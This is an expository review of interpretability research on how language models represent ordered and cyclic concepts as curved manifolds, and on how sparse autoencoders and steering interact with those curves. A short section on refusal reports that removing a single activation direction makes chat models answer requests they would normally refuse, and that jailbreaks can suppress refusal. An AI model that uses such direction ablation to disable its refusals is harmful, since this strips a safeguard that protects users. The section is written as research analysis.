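A value like a year needs only one coordinate, but *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) points out that representing it along a straight line restricts what the next layer can compute. A linear readout from a line can only rise or fall steadily, so it can't be highest for 1950 and lower on both sides. If the activation also has a coordinate for the square of the year, a weighted sum of the two coordinates can peak in the middle, and the years then lie on a curve. Each extra function that later layers need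 may bend the curve into another dimension.

Their theory treats a feature as a set of values with distances between them. It assumes that each value has its own direction, that nearby values have nearby directions, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d². The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is then 2 − 2g(d²). Since g(0) = 1, this is approximately −2g′(0)·d² when d is small. The length of a short step along the curve these vectors trace is therefore approximately proportional to d, and the total length of a path along the curve is proportional to the length of the matching path through the feature's values. Distances along the curve should therefore be meaningful, even though straight-line distances in activation space can be misleading.

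Modell and colleagues tested this on GPT-2's representation of the years 1900 to 1999. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order (a rank correlation above 0.99), but recent years were further apart. When they placed each year on a scale by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, distances along the curve matched distances on that scale with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. However, they chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed to fit. Calendar dates in an OpenAI embedding model fitted a plain circular scale with a correlation of 0.97, and colours fitted the colour wheel less well.

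Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the curves to the training text. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. January and March, for example, co-occur about as often, relative to their overall frequencies, as June and August. Word embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of a table of such co-occurrences. When the entries depend only on the distance around a cycle, those eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves, and plotting a sine against a cosine of the same frequency gives a circle.

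### Seven days by hand

Suppose the similarity between two weekdays halves with each day between them: 1 for the same day, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 at two days' distance and 0.125 at three, counting the shorter way around the week. The eigenvalue for waves that go around k times per week is

λ_k = 1 + 2 × [0.5 cos(2πk/7) + 0.25 cos(4πk/7) + 0.125 cos(6πk/7)].

The case k = 0 is the average of all the days, which PCA subtracts. Each other value of k gives a circle of radius √(2λ_k/7).

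| Turns per week (k) | λ_k | Radius | Share of variance | Order of the days around the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.61 | 61% | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 23% | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 17% | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

A plot of the first two components shows a perfect ring of weekdays, but it leaves out 39% of the variance. The seven points span six dimensions, and the curve through them ripples in and out of the plane of the ring. Modell and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mistral, where weekdays and months look circular in the first two components but rise and fall along the third. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports such ripples in a curve that represents the number of characters in a line.

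The days form a ring only if neighbouring days are more similar than other pairs. If all pairs were equally similar, the three eigenvalues would be equal and the points would form a regular simplex in six dimensions. Between these extremes, the shape is closer to a circle the more similar neighbours are relative to other pairs.

Karkada and colleagues tested their theory by deleting all co-occurrences between two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia. The months (excluding the ambiguous word "May") still formed a circle in the right order, because thousands of other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near December and "beach" near August, and patterns like these are enough to put the months in order. The theory also explains why linear probes can read the latitude of a city or the date of an event from activations. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a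 straight line, so a linear probe can succeed even when the model's representation is curved.

The proofs apply to word embeddings, and the match with language models is empirical. The theory also leaves out the effect of context, although the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. If text statistics alone produce the circle, a model can acquire it without using it for anything. This fits GPT-2, which has the circles but can't do the arithmetic. The theory did not explain hierarchies, but the more recent *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes them to co-occurrence as well.

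### Curves from smooth data

The same mathematics means that PCA produces waves from almost any smoothly varying data. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves that if a point wanders at random through a space of many dimensions, plotting any two principal components of its path gives a Lissajous curve, whose two coordinates are both sine waves. Most of the variance falls on the first few components, so the plot looks like a real low-dimensional pattern. The same problem occurs in neuroscience. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses work by Maxwell Shinn in which PCA produced oscillations from signals that were only smooth or shifted in time.

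For a random walk, the first principal component follows half a wave and the second a whole one, so plotting one against the other gives a U. The years of the twentieth century form a U in several models, but this shape alone is little evidence of anything beyond nearby years having similar activations. A closed ring of months is stronger evidence because it requires December to be close to January, which a random walk from January to December wouldn't produce. The ring still shows only that similarity follows the cycle.

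Several of the controls above give stronger evidence because they don't rely on how a plot looks. The helix fit failed when the numbers were in random order. "Very late on Monday" fell in the right place on a plane chosen without it. The Mess3 fractal followed from a calculation, and editing the weekday circle changed the model's answers. Bhalla and colleagues used PCA to find curves for age, temperature and colour in Llama3.1-8B, but they also report that outputs changed smoothly when they moved activations between the averages for neighbouring values.

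### Comparing rival shapes

Most of these studies tested one shape at a time. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, let several compete. Each candidate shape is a rule for how far apart two labelled values should be. For dates on a circle, with the year scaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance between two dates that differ by δ is

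d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)).

The target distance for a line is δ, and for clusters it is 0 within a category and 1 between categories. The method finds the linear projection of the activations into three dimensions whose distances best match these targets. The stress S measures the mismatch on held-out examples as the sum of squared errors in distance divided by the sum of squared target distances. The researchers report −log S, so higher values mean a better fit.

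The table shows which of seven shapes did best on questions about three people and a time, for five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

| Values | Question | Best shape | −log S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Who was first? | Circle | 2.5–3.3 |
| Dates | Who was born in a given season? | Clusters | 6.0–8.5 |
| Historical events | Who is the oldest? | Semicircle | 2.0–2.6 |
| Frequencies, from daily to every few years | Who does it more often? | Logarithmic line | 3.7–3.9 |
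| Times of day | Who was the last? | Circle (semicircle in one model) | 1.1–1.5 |

The same dates form a circle or a set of clusters depending on the question, so a concept doesn't have one fixed shape in a model. The logarithmic line is less certain, because the researchers chose frequencies that were logarithmically spaced.

The main control against overfitting is to shuffle the labels. On a task about durations, shuffling lowered the score for a line from between 2.2 and 2.6 to about 0.5, whereas a method that could fit any data to any shape would have scored well both times. The differences between candidate shapes were much smaller, and the researchers needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate the best shape from the second best. For cities, a sphere scored higher than a flat map in three models, but the margin in Llama-3.2-3B, for example, was only 2.29 to 1.93.

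They also added random noise to the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Noise in just the two dimensions found for dates lowered the model's accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model depends on the information in those two dimensions, but not that the dates must be arranged in a circle, because noise would do the same damage to any other arrangement that kept them apart.

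The method can only rank shapes listed in advance, and none of the seven is a helix or a rippled loop. It ranks the circle first even for a curve that spans six dimensions, if one of the curve's projections is round.

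## How sparse autoencoders represent curved concepts

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a curve accurately even though no single latent shows its shape. Two studies examine how latents behave along such curves. One follows a character count through a whole computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The other compares five autoencoder designs on nine concepts in Llama-3.1-8B.

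### Deciding when to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict a line break in such text, a model needs the number of characters so far in the line, the line width and the length of the next word. It has to compute these numbers from tokens alone. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Haiku does this.

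The researchers' main example has lines up to 50 characters wide. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long. The next word is "aluminum", which with a space would bring the line to 51 characters, so Haiku should break the line first. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because the line would end at 46. To measure this behavior systematically, the researchers replaced the line breaks in prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places at every width.

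A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. As with other curved features, this good fit doesn't mean Haiku has a single "character count" direction.

The researchers averaged the strength of each latent in a 10-million-latent crosscoder at every character count and found ten that rise and fall smoothly along the line. One covers roughly 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another roughly 45 to 65. At most counts, two of the ten are active, and the ranges get wider further along the line.

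They also averaged the layer 2 activations at each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance of these 150 averages, which form a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three components. Reconstructions from the ten latents alone follow almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the atoms. The latents tile the curve, and neighbouring latents overlap enough to interpolate between their atoms.

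The curve also ripples. The researchers trained one logistic probe for each count. Each probe responds most strongly at its own count, less at nearby counts, and slightly more again at counts further away. This happens because a sharp peak takes many of the waves described in the previous section, and a sum of only a few leaves ripples beside it. In a simulation, 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracting its nearest neighbours and repelling all the others, also settled into a rippled curve. Ripples therefore seem to be a side effect of fitting many distinguishable values into a few dimensions.

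### Comparing two curves

Haiku has to compare the current count with the width of the lines. The token for each line break has its own latents for the width of the line it ends, so the comparison is between two tokens and is made by attention. An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and an earlier token's activation by another. The dot product of the results determines how much information the head brings in from the earlier token.

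When count and width lie on curves, the two matrices can rotate one set of positions against the other, so that the dot product peaks near the margin. If each lay on a straight line, the dot product would keep growing as the line of text filled up. As a simplified example, we can place both counts and widths on a circle at 2 degrees per character and let the head rotate the count forward by five characters. The dot product is then highest when five characters are left, whatever the width. Adding a second circle that turns five times as fast makes the peak narrower. The table shows the result for a width of 50.

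| Count | Characters left | Slow circle | Fast circle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 42 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 35 | 15 | 0.94 | −0.17 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.64 | −0.34 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 41 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The last row shows a false peak, an exaggerated version of the ripples in Haiku. Small false peaks have little effect, because attention turns modest differences between dot products into large differences in attention weight.

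Haiku has several such boundary heads, each with a different offset. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, but the outputs of three heads add up to a curve in two dimensions on which the numbers of characters left are evenly spaced. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a single flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

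Several heads also produce the count itself. In the first layer, five heads each write along a nearly straight ray, and only the sum of their outputs is curved. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens after it, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. In effect, the heads multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

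### Ablation, substitution and illusions

To test whether Haiku uses this curve, the researchers first set the activation's component in the count subspace to zero at an early layer. Haiku's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break.

A more precise test changed the apparent character count in the "aluminum" example. The researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing the activations within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

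This shows that Haiku uses the information in that subspace, but not that it uses the curvature, because swapping one average for another would work just as well if the 150 averages lay in no particular order. The attention weights are better evidence for the curve, since the boundary heads' matrices align counts with slightly larger widths, while those of a random head in the same layer don't.

The researchers also used their account to predict a mistake the model would make. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example shifted these heads' attention away from the last line break and disrupted the prediction, which the researchers compare to a visual illusion. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, but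 a few, mainly code delimiters such as ">>" and "}}", lowered it a lot. The probability fell further for strings that shifted the counting heads' attention more. This is only a correlation, but it follows from the proposed mechanism and would be hard to guess without knowing that mechanism.

### Two descriptions of one object

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the ten latents and the curve are two descriptions of the same object. The count can be read either from which latents are active and how strongly, or from a position on the curve. Apart from reconstruction error, both descriptions contain the same information.

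The description in terms of latents is true, but it is more complicated than the one in terms of curves. If ten latents cover the counts and ten cover the widths, describing a boundary head takes 100 interactions between pairs of latents. In terms of the curves, the head performs one rotation. The researchers call the extra effort of using latents a "complexity tax".

The researchers still needed the latents. They had first tried to understand line breaking with probes and interventions alone and made little progress. The latents led them to distinguish the character count from the line width, and to discover that the width is represented only at line breaks, which they had not expected. Even then, dozens of latents looked vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only on text with controlled widths. The curve was easy to compute because characters can be counted. Most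 concepts have no known scale like this, so the simpler description is often unavailable.

The equivalence also depends on how cleanly the crosscoder tiled this curve. Crosscoders of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges, though a few ranges split. For example, three latents cover about 20 to 45 characters, one at all line widths, one mainly in wide lines and one mainly near the margin. Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory in which common manifolds can absorb ever more latents, but they were unsure what would happen on rippled curves. This curve shows no sign of absorbing latents in that way. In the image network InceptionV1, however, they found that a meaningful share of 7,680 latents had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. These latents could be fine tiles or duplicates.

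### Other models and other counts

Outsiders can't examine Haiku's activations, so several groups have looked for the same curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), the broadest attempt, used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often each model predicted a line break where one was due, how well a linear probe recovered the count at the best layer, and how much of the averages' variance lay in three principal components.

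| Model | Breaks predicted | Best layer | Probe R² | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Pythia-160M | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The curve therefore isn't unique to Haiku. Model size doesn't explain which models can do the task, since the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410M. T-Tech suspect that the training text matters more. A count that a probe can read isn't enough for the task either. The two Pythia models have almost the same probe score, but one predicts nearly twice as many line breaks as the other.

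The count was most readable in the early to middle layers, rather than the first two as in Haiku, and three components were usually enough, while Haiku's curve needed six. The data may explain part of this difference. When every line is 150 characters wide, the count and the number of characters left always add up to 150, so a probe can't tell them apart. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by varying the width.

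T-Tech also report that the points rotate steadily in the plane of the first two components, by 1.94 degrees per character in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 290 degrees over a whole line. This rotation is weak evidence for a clock-like mechanism, because PCA produces a U from any smooth sequence, and that U can sweep up to about 270 degrees around its centre. The study includes no interventions, so it doesn't show that these models use the curve.

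Public sparse autoencoders tile the curve in much the same way. For example, one Llama latent is most active near position 62, and the peaks of the 20 latents that vary most with position span almost the whole line. Projecting the averages onto the space spanned by selected atoms kept the curve nearly intact in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. But the automated descriptions of these latents often omitted their connection with position.

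Results for other ordered quantities are more mixed. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, table position and number size in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. For bracket depth and table columns, the first principal component held more than 90% of the variance between the average activations for each value. Indentation needed two or three components. Number size needed four or five, and its averages were in no clear order.

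Bassi and Tomar count the first two as replications of the curve in Haiku, which seems too generous. A curve that twists through six dimensions wouldn't have 90% of its variance in one. For brackets in Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 had its own direction while depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so the pattern looks more like a marker of whether a token is inside a bracket than a count of depth. When they replaced a token's component in the top three directions with that of a token with a different value, probe accuracy fell far more than when they did the same with random directions. This shows where the information is, but they didn't test whether the models' outputs changed.

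### Five designs on nine concepts

The crosscoder tiled Haiku's count fairly neatly, with ten latents. Bhalla and colleagues found a less tidy picture in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained 25 autoencoders on layer 19, each with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, using five designs: ReLU with L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Their main analysis used the 16 that explained more than 85% of the variance.

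The nine concepts were colour, temperature, age, place, time of the week, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. For most of them the researchers filled a value into a fixed sentence, such as "They are 40 years old", and recorded the activation at the last token. They then applied the capture test from their synthetic benchmark, which measures how much of a shape a few chosen latents reconstruct on their own.

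If an autoencoder had captured a shape, the score would level off once the number of latents reached the shape's ambient dimension. The average score across concepts and autoencoder designs kept rising well beyond that point. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that all these autoencoders dilute the shapes.

The conclusion is probably right, but the test makes dilution look somewhat worse than it is. As in the synthetic test, even a perfect circle around zero takes three latents instead of two. The ambient dimension of a real shape is also hard to determine. Haiku's character count looks like a helix in three components but needs six. If ages and years ripple in the same way, some of the extra latents are necessary.

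The researchers also plotted how strongly each latent fired against the value of the concept. Neuroscientists call such a plot a tuning curve and use it to describe cells that respond to one place in a room or one angle of an edge. Most of the latents had smooth, overlapping tuning curves, each covering part of the range. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports that a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the temperature scale and one labelled for extreme heat fires at the other.

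For calendar years, by contrast, most autoencoders have some latents that respond to the last digit, and so fire every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues treat this as a fragmented curve, but it could also be a sensible division into two parts, since a helix with a period of ten has the same two components. Tokenization may also play a role. Llama 3.1 splits a four-digit year into a token with the first three digits and a token with the last one, so an activation recorded at the final "7" of 1997 would contain that digit anyway.

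For the weekdays, the researchers sampled points throughout the space of the first three principal components and coloured each by its most active latent. Each day had its own region, but the regions' shape depended on the autoencoder's design. TopK autoencoders divided the space by angle and ReLU autoencoders divided it with flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' theory predicts.

Bhalla and colleagues then compared autoencoders of different designs. The atoms matched poorly, and the latents' activity on random text matched only slightly better, but the activity matched closely on points from a single shape. The researchers infer that autoencoders preserve the geometry even when individual latents differ. That is true, but it follows almost automatically from good reconstruction, which requires the latents' strengths to contain the shape in some form.

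### Grouping latents by when they fire

If a shape is spread over many latents, researchers have to work out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms by cosine similarity, which was enough to find the weekdays in GPT-2, but this method often fails. With one atom per day on the weekday circle, only neighbouring atoms point in similar directions, so similarity can link more distant atoms only through the ones between them. Under subspace capture, the atoms may all be at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero.

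Counting how often two latents fire together has different problems. A latent that is active on half of all tokens often fires together with almost any other latent. Two latents can also fire together only because something else causes both to fire. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are about the weather. A "cold" latent fires alone on 45 of these, a "hot" latent fires alone on 45, and both fire on 5. Neither fires on any other text. Over all 1,000 texts, they fire together twice as often as chance predicts, so they seem to go together. Within the weather texts, they fire together only a fifth as often as chance predicts, which shows that they cover different parts of one scale.

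Bhalla and colleagues separate these effects with the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Reduce each latent to sᵢ = +1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't.
2. Assume that a pattern of active latents has a probability proportional to exp(sum over pairs of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + sum of hᵢsᵢ). The number hᵢ sets how often latent i fires in general, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how directly latents i and j affect each other's chances.
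3. Fit these numbers to the data. In this model, the probability that latent i is active, given all the others, is σ(2hᵢ + 2 × the sum of Jᵢⱼsⱼ), with the same function σ as in logistic regression. The fit therefore resembles training one logistic regression per latent to predict it from the rest, with a penalty that removes weak couplings.
4. Group latents with strong couplings of either sign. Latents that exclude each other count as related, just like latents that fire together.
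5. Keep a group if a few principal components hold most of the variance of its strengths, which suggests a low-dimensional shape.

The coupling between two latents is zero exactly when they are independent given all the others. In the weather texts, the coupling between "cold" and "hot" would be about −1.1. The signs of the couplings also help to classify a group. Mostly positive couplings in a small group indicate capture, mostly negative couplings in a large group indicate tiling, and a mix of signs indicates dilution. Diluted groups are the hardest for the method to find because they have no clear borders.

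The researchers compared the couplings with four simpler measures on the three best latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Couplings separated the three groups clearly, while cosine similarity and ordinary correlation didn't. But conditional co-activation, which is how often one latent fires when another does, worked about as well as the couplings. The test included only nine latents, so there is little evidence yet that the more elaborate model is worth the added complexity.

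They then ran the procedure without labels on a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents. It found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which they already knew about, and one they hadn't looked for. This group arranges scientific statements by uncertainty, meaning how much measurement error or imprecision they describe. It is a good example of what the method could discover, but the only evidence so far is a plot and the texts behind it. The paper reports no intervention on this shape and no results on shuffled activity to show how often such groups appear by chance.

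Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping a workaround. Goodfire, where most of them work, doesn't consider it the most efficient approach and is developing new designs, because featurizers built around subspaces could prevent the fragmentation.

### Does curvature explain the failures?

Bhalla and colleagues also argue that curved concepts explain three well-known complaints about sparse autoencoders: two training runs give different dictionaries, steering with single latents works badly, and many latents are hard to interpret. They offer this as a natural consequence of the geometry and don't test it separately.

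**Unstable dictionaries.** Differences in how runs tile a circle can't explain much of the measured instability. A circle has no preferred starting point, so two runs could tile it equally well at different angles. But the studies of repeated runs counted two atoms as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees. If both runs place four or more atoms evenly around a circle, each atom is at most 45 degrees from one in the other run, so every atom has a match however far the tiling has turned. Surfaces with more dimensions leave more room for disagreement, because it takes many more atoms to cover them this closely.

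Other evidence suggests that curvature is neither necessary nor sufficient for features to be unstable. The toy model in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* had 100 straight features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had random directions and reappeared in nearly every run. The other 20 shared a plane and reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although nothing in the data was curved. In contrast, Haiku's character count is strongly curved, but crosscoders of different sizes tile it in nearly the same way. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line fixes the first tile and the others follow from it, which wouldn't work on a closed circle. The training objective of ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty clearly favors tiling circles, yet this design was the most repeatable in GPT-2.

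One direct test would be to check whether unstable latents belong to curved groups more often than stable latents that fire equally often. Another would be to train several autoencoders on each of two synthetic datasets. The features would fill the same subspaces at the same frequencies in both, but would form curves in one and separate straight directions in the other. If curvature matters, only the dataset with curves should give different atoms in each run.

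The geometric argument is stronger for weak steering. On a weekday circle of radius 1, adding Thursday's atom to a Monday activation doesn't give a normal Thursday at any strength. At strength 1, the result lies in a direction halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, at less than half the normal distance from the centre. At strength 3, it is close to Thursday's direction but more than twice as far from the centre as any real weekday.

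But curvature can't be the only reason single latents steer badly. Many of the concepts in AxBench were particular words or narrow topics, which don't obviously lie on a circle or scale, and single latents steered badly on those too, as did other fixed directions such as linear probes. If curvature is the main cause, single latents should steer clearly worse on measurably curved concepts than on straight ones that are equally easy to detect. Nobody seems to have made that comparison.

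**Unclear latents.** A latent that covers characters 35 to 55 of a line is hard to recognise from a handful of example texts, and T-Tech's results show that automated descriptions miss such roles. The temperature latents have clear labels, but these are incomplete, since neither "cold weather" nor "extreme heat" refers to a scale. Absorption also makes latents hard to describe, and it occurs with straight features. To find out how much curvature contributes, researchers could write one description for each group of latents and use it to predict when each member fires. If the members are pieces of one shape, the shared description should beat separate descriptions by more than it does for groups that merely share a topic.

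## Interventions along directions and along curves

A probe can read information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses a representation, researchers change it while the model runs and check whether the output changes as expected. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the input stays the same and the researchers control what changes.

Changing an activation along a direction may move it to a point the model never produces on its own, so the effect may not reflect normal processing. Success with one direction also doesn't mean that no other direction would work. Replacing one activation with another can show that a model uses some information, such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, without showing that the model uses the shape of the curve that represents it.

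### Adding and removing a direction

If h is an activation and r is a direction of length 1, adding the direction with strength α gives

h + αr,

and removing it gives

h − (r·h)r.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) both adds a direction to activations and removes it from them. For example, suppose the activation is h = (2, 1) and the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 2. Adding r at strength 1 gives (2.6, 1.8) and raises the dot product to 3. Removing the component of h along r gives (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the dot product to zero.

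Adding r requires choosing a strength. A weak push may do nothing, and a strong one can make the text incoherent. Removing r doesn't require this choice, but it also deletes part of every other feature whose direction overlaps with r. Removal sets the activation's dot product with r to zero, which isn't always a neutral value. If activations without the concept typically have a dot product of 1, removal pushes them below that level.

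### Refusal

The best-known success concerns refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used one mean-difference direction for each model. Removing it made models answer requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The paper concludes that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

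Later work found that it isn't the only such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of directions, meaning all the sums

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_k b_k, with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where the b's are perpendicular to each other. In every model tested, the researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in which randomly chosen directions also controlled refusal.

A cone doesn't prove that refusal is a five-dimensional feature. Suppose later layers trigger a refusal when the sum of five perpendicular coordinates is high enough. Pushing along any of the five raises the sum, and removing any of them can lower it enough to prevent a refusal, but the layers still read only one direction. To show that refusal has several mechanisms, researchers have to check whether the directions work independently. *Minionese* (2026) notes in its summary of this research that this check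 must also cover nonlinear effects.

The same summary describes evidence that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. A model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. The refusal direction therefore seems to control the model's response more than its representation of harmfulness.

### When steering vectors are unreliable

Many behaviours are harder to steer than refusal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun computed a steering vector by averaging the differences within 250 pairs of activations, one with an answer that showed the behaviour and one with an answer that didn't. Adding this vector worked well for some behaviours and badly for others, and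 on some prompts it made the behaviour less likely.

Two geometric measures predicted how well a behaviour could be steered:

- **Directional agreement** is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector.
- **Separability** is the distance between the two groups along the steering vector, relative to their spread.

When either was higher, steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer prompts. Agreement among the differences also affects the steering vector's length. If all the differences have length 1 and their average cosine with the steering vector is 0.3, the steering vector has length 0.3, because the parts of the differences perpendicular to it cancel out when averaged.

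Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well on average, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one vector tended to be hard to steer with the others. The wording of the prompts therefore probably doesn't explain why some behaviours are hard to steer.

Braun attributes this to the model representing many behaviours nonlinearly, which makes a single direction too simple. This is possible, but low agreement can also occur without curvature. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that even when a concept is linear, a direction computed from limited data can pick up other features that occur with it. The model may also lack any general representation of the behaviour, in which case the 250 differences have little in common.

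The way researchers compute the direction matters too. In AxBench, the mean difference steered better than a linear probe, although both detected concepts well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) offers a simple explanation: only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference affects the behaviour. When two directions may cause the same amount of side effects,

effect of the probe / effect of the mean difference ≈ (ratio of allowed strengths) × (cosine between them).

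The probes had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as pushes along the mean difference. Their predicted effect is therefore about one third to two thirds that of the mean difference. Across 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of at least 0.91 in all six cases, though the predictions were too low in two places.

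### A straight path across the week

Steering with a mean difference moves the activation along a straight line. On a circle of weekdays with radius 1, Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, or 154 degrees. The midpoint of the line between them is cos(77°) = 0.22 from the centre. The table shows the activation's dot product with each day's direction along the first half of the path, and the second half mirrors the first.

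| Share of the way | Distance from centre | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 25% | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.41 | −0.01 | −0.43 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.12 | −0.14 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the highest dot product is only 0.20, so the activation doesn't clearly encode any weekday. Tuesday has the highest dot product for a short stretch, but only because Monday's falls faster. Tuesday's own dot product falls the whole way, since a dot product can't peak in the middle of a straight line.

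The problem grows with the length of the step. Halfway from Monday to Tuesday, the distance from the centre is still 0.90. A useful measure is the distance along the curve divided by the straight-line distance, which is 1.03 for a step of one day and 1.38 for a step of three. *PersonaManifold* (2026) applies this ratio to pairs of personas in language models. Straight and curved paths nearly coincided when the ratio was low. When it was high, the straight path crossed regions without any observed personas, and the model's output became incoherent.

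### Following the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared steering along straight lines with steering along curves in Llama 3.1 8B. Using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", they averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the activation with points along either the curve or a straight line.

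Intervening along the curve moved the model's answer steadily through the days in between. Intervening along the straight line made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any possible answer. This fits the weak encoding in the middle of the ideal circle.

To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers fitted a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities. For an output p, they found the point q on that curve with the smallest distance

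−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …),

which is zero when the two match, and accumulated these distances along the path. Lower is better.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path was better by a factor of 2.8 on average, but the comparison strongly favours it. Between Monday and Thursday, the curve passes close to the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which normally accompany those answers, while the straight path uses only the two endpoints. A path of straight segments from each day to the next would better test whether the curvature itself matters.

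A second experiment avoids part of this problem. The researchers started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to lie on the activation curve. These activations followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This is better evidence that the two shapes are linked. However, the activations came from layer 28 of 32, where they probably already resemble the output.

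The method also worked on a grid of 25 arbitrary words whose arrangement the model had to infer from the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues could change the position along one axis of the grid with little effect on the other. But in all these language tasks, the concept being changed is also the model's answer, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested traits like refusal or sycophancy, which affect whole responses.

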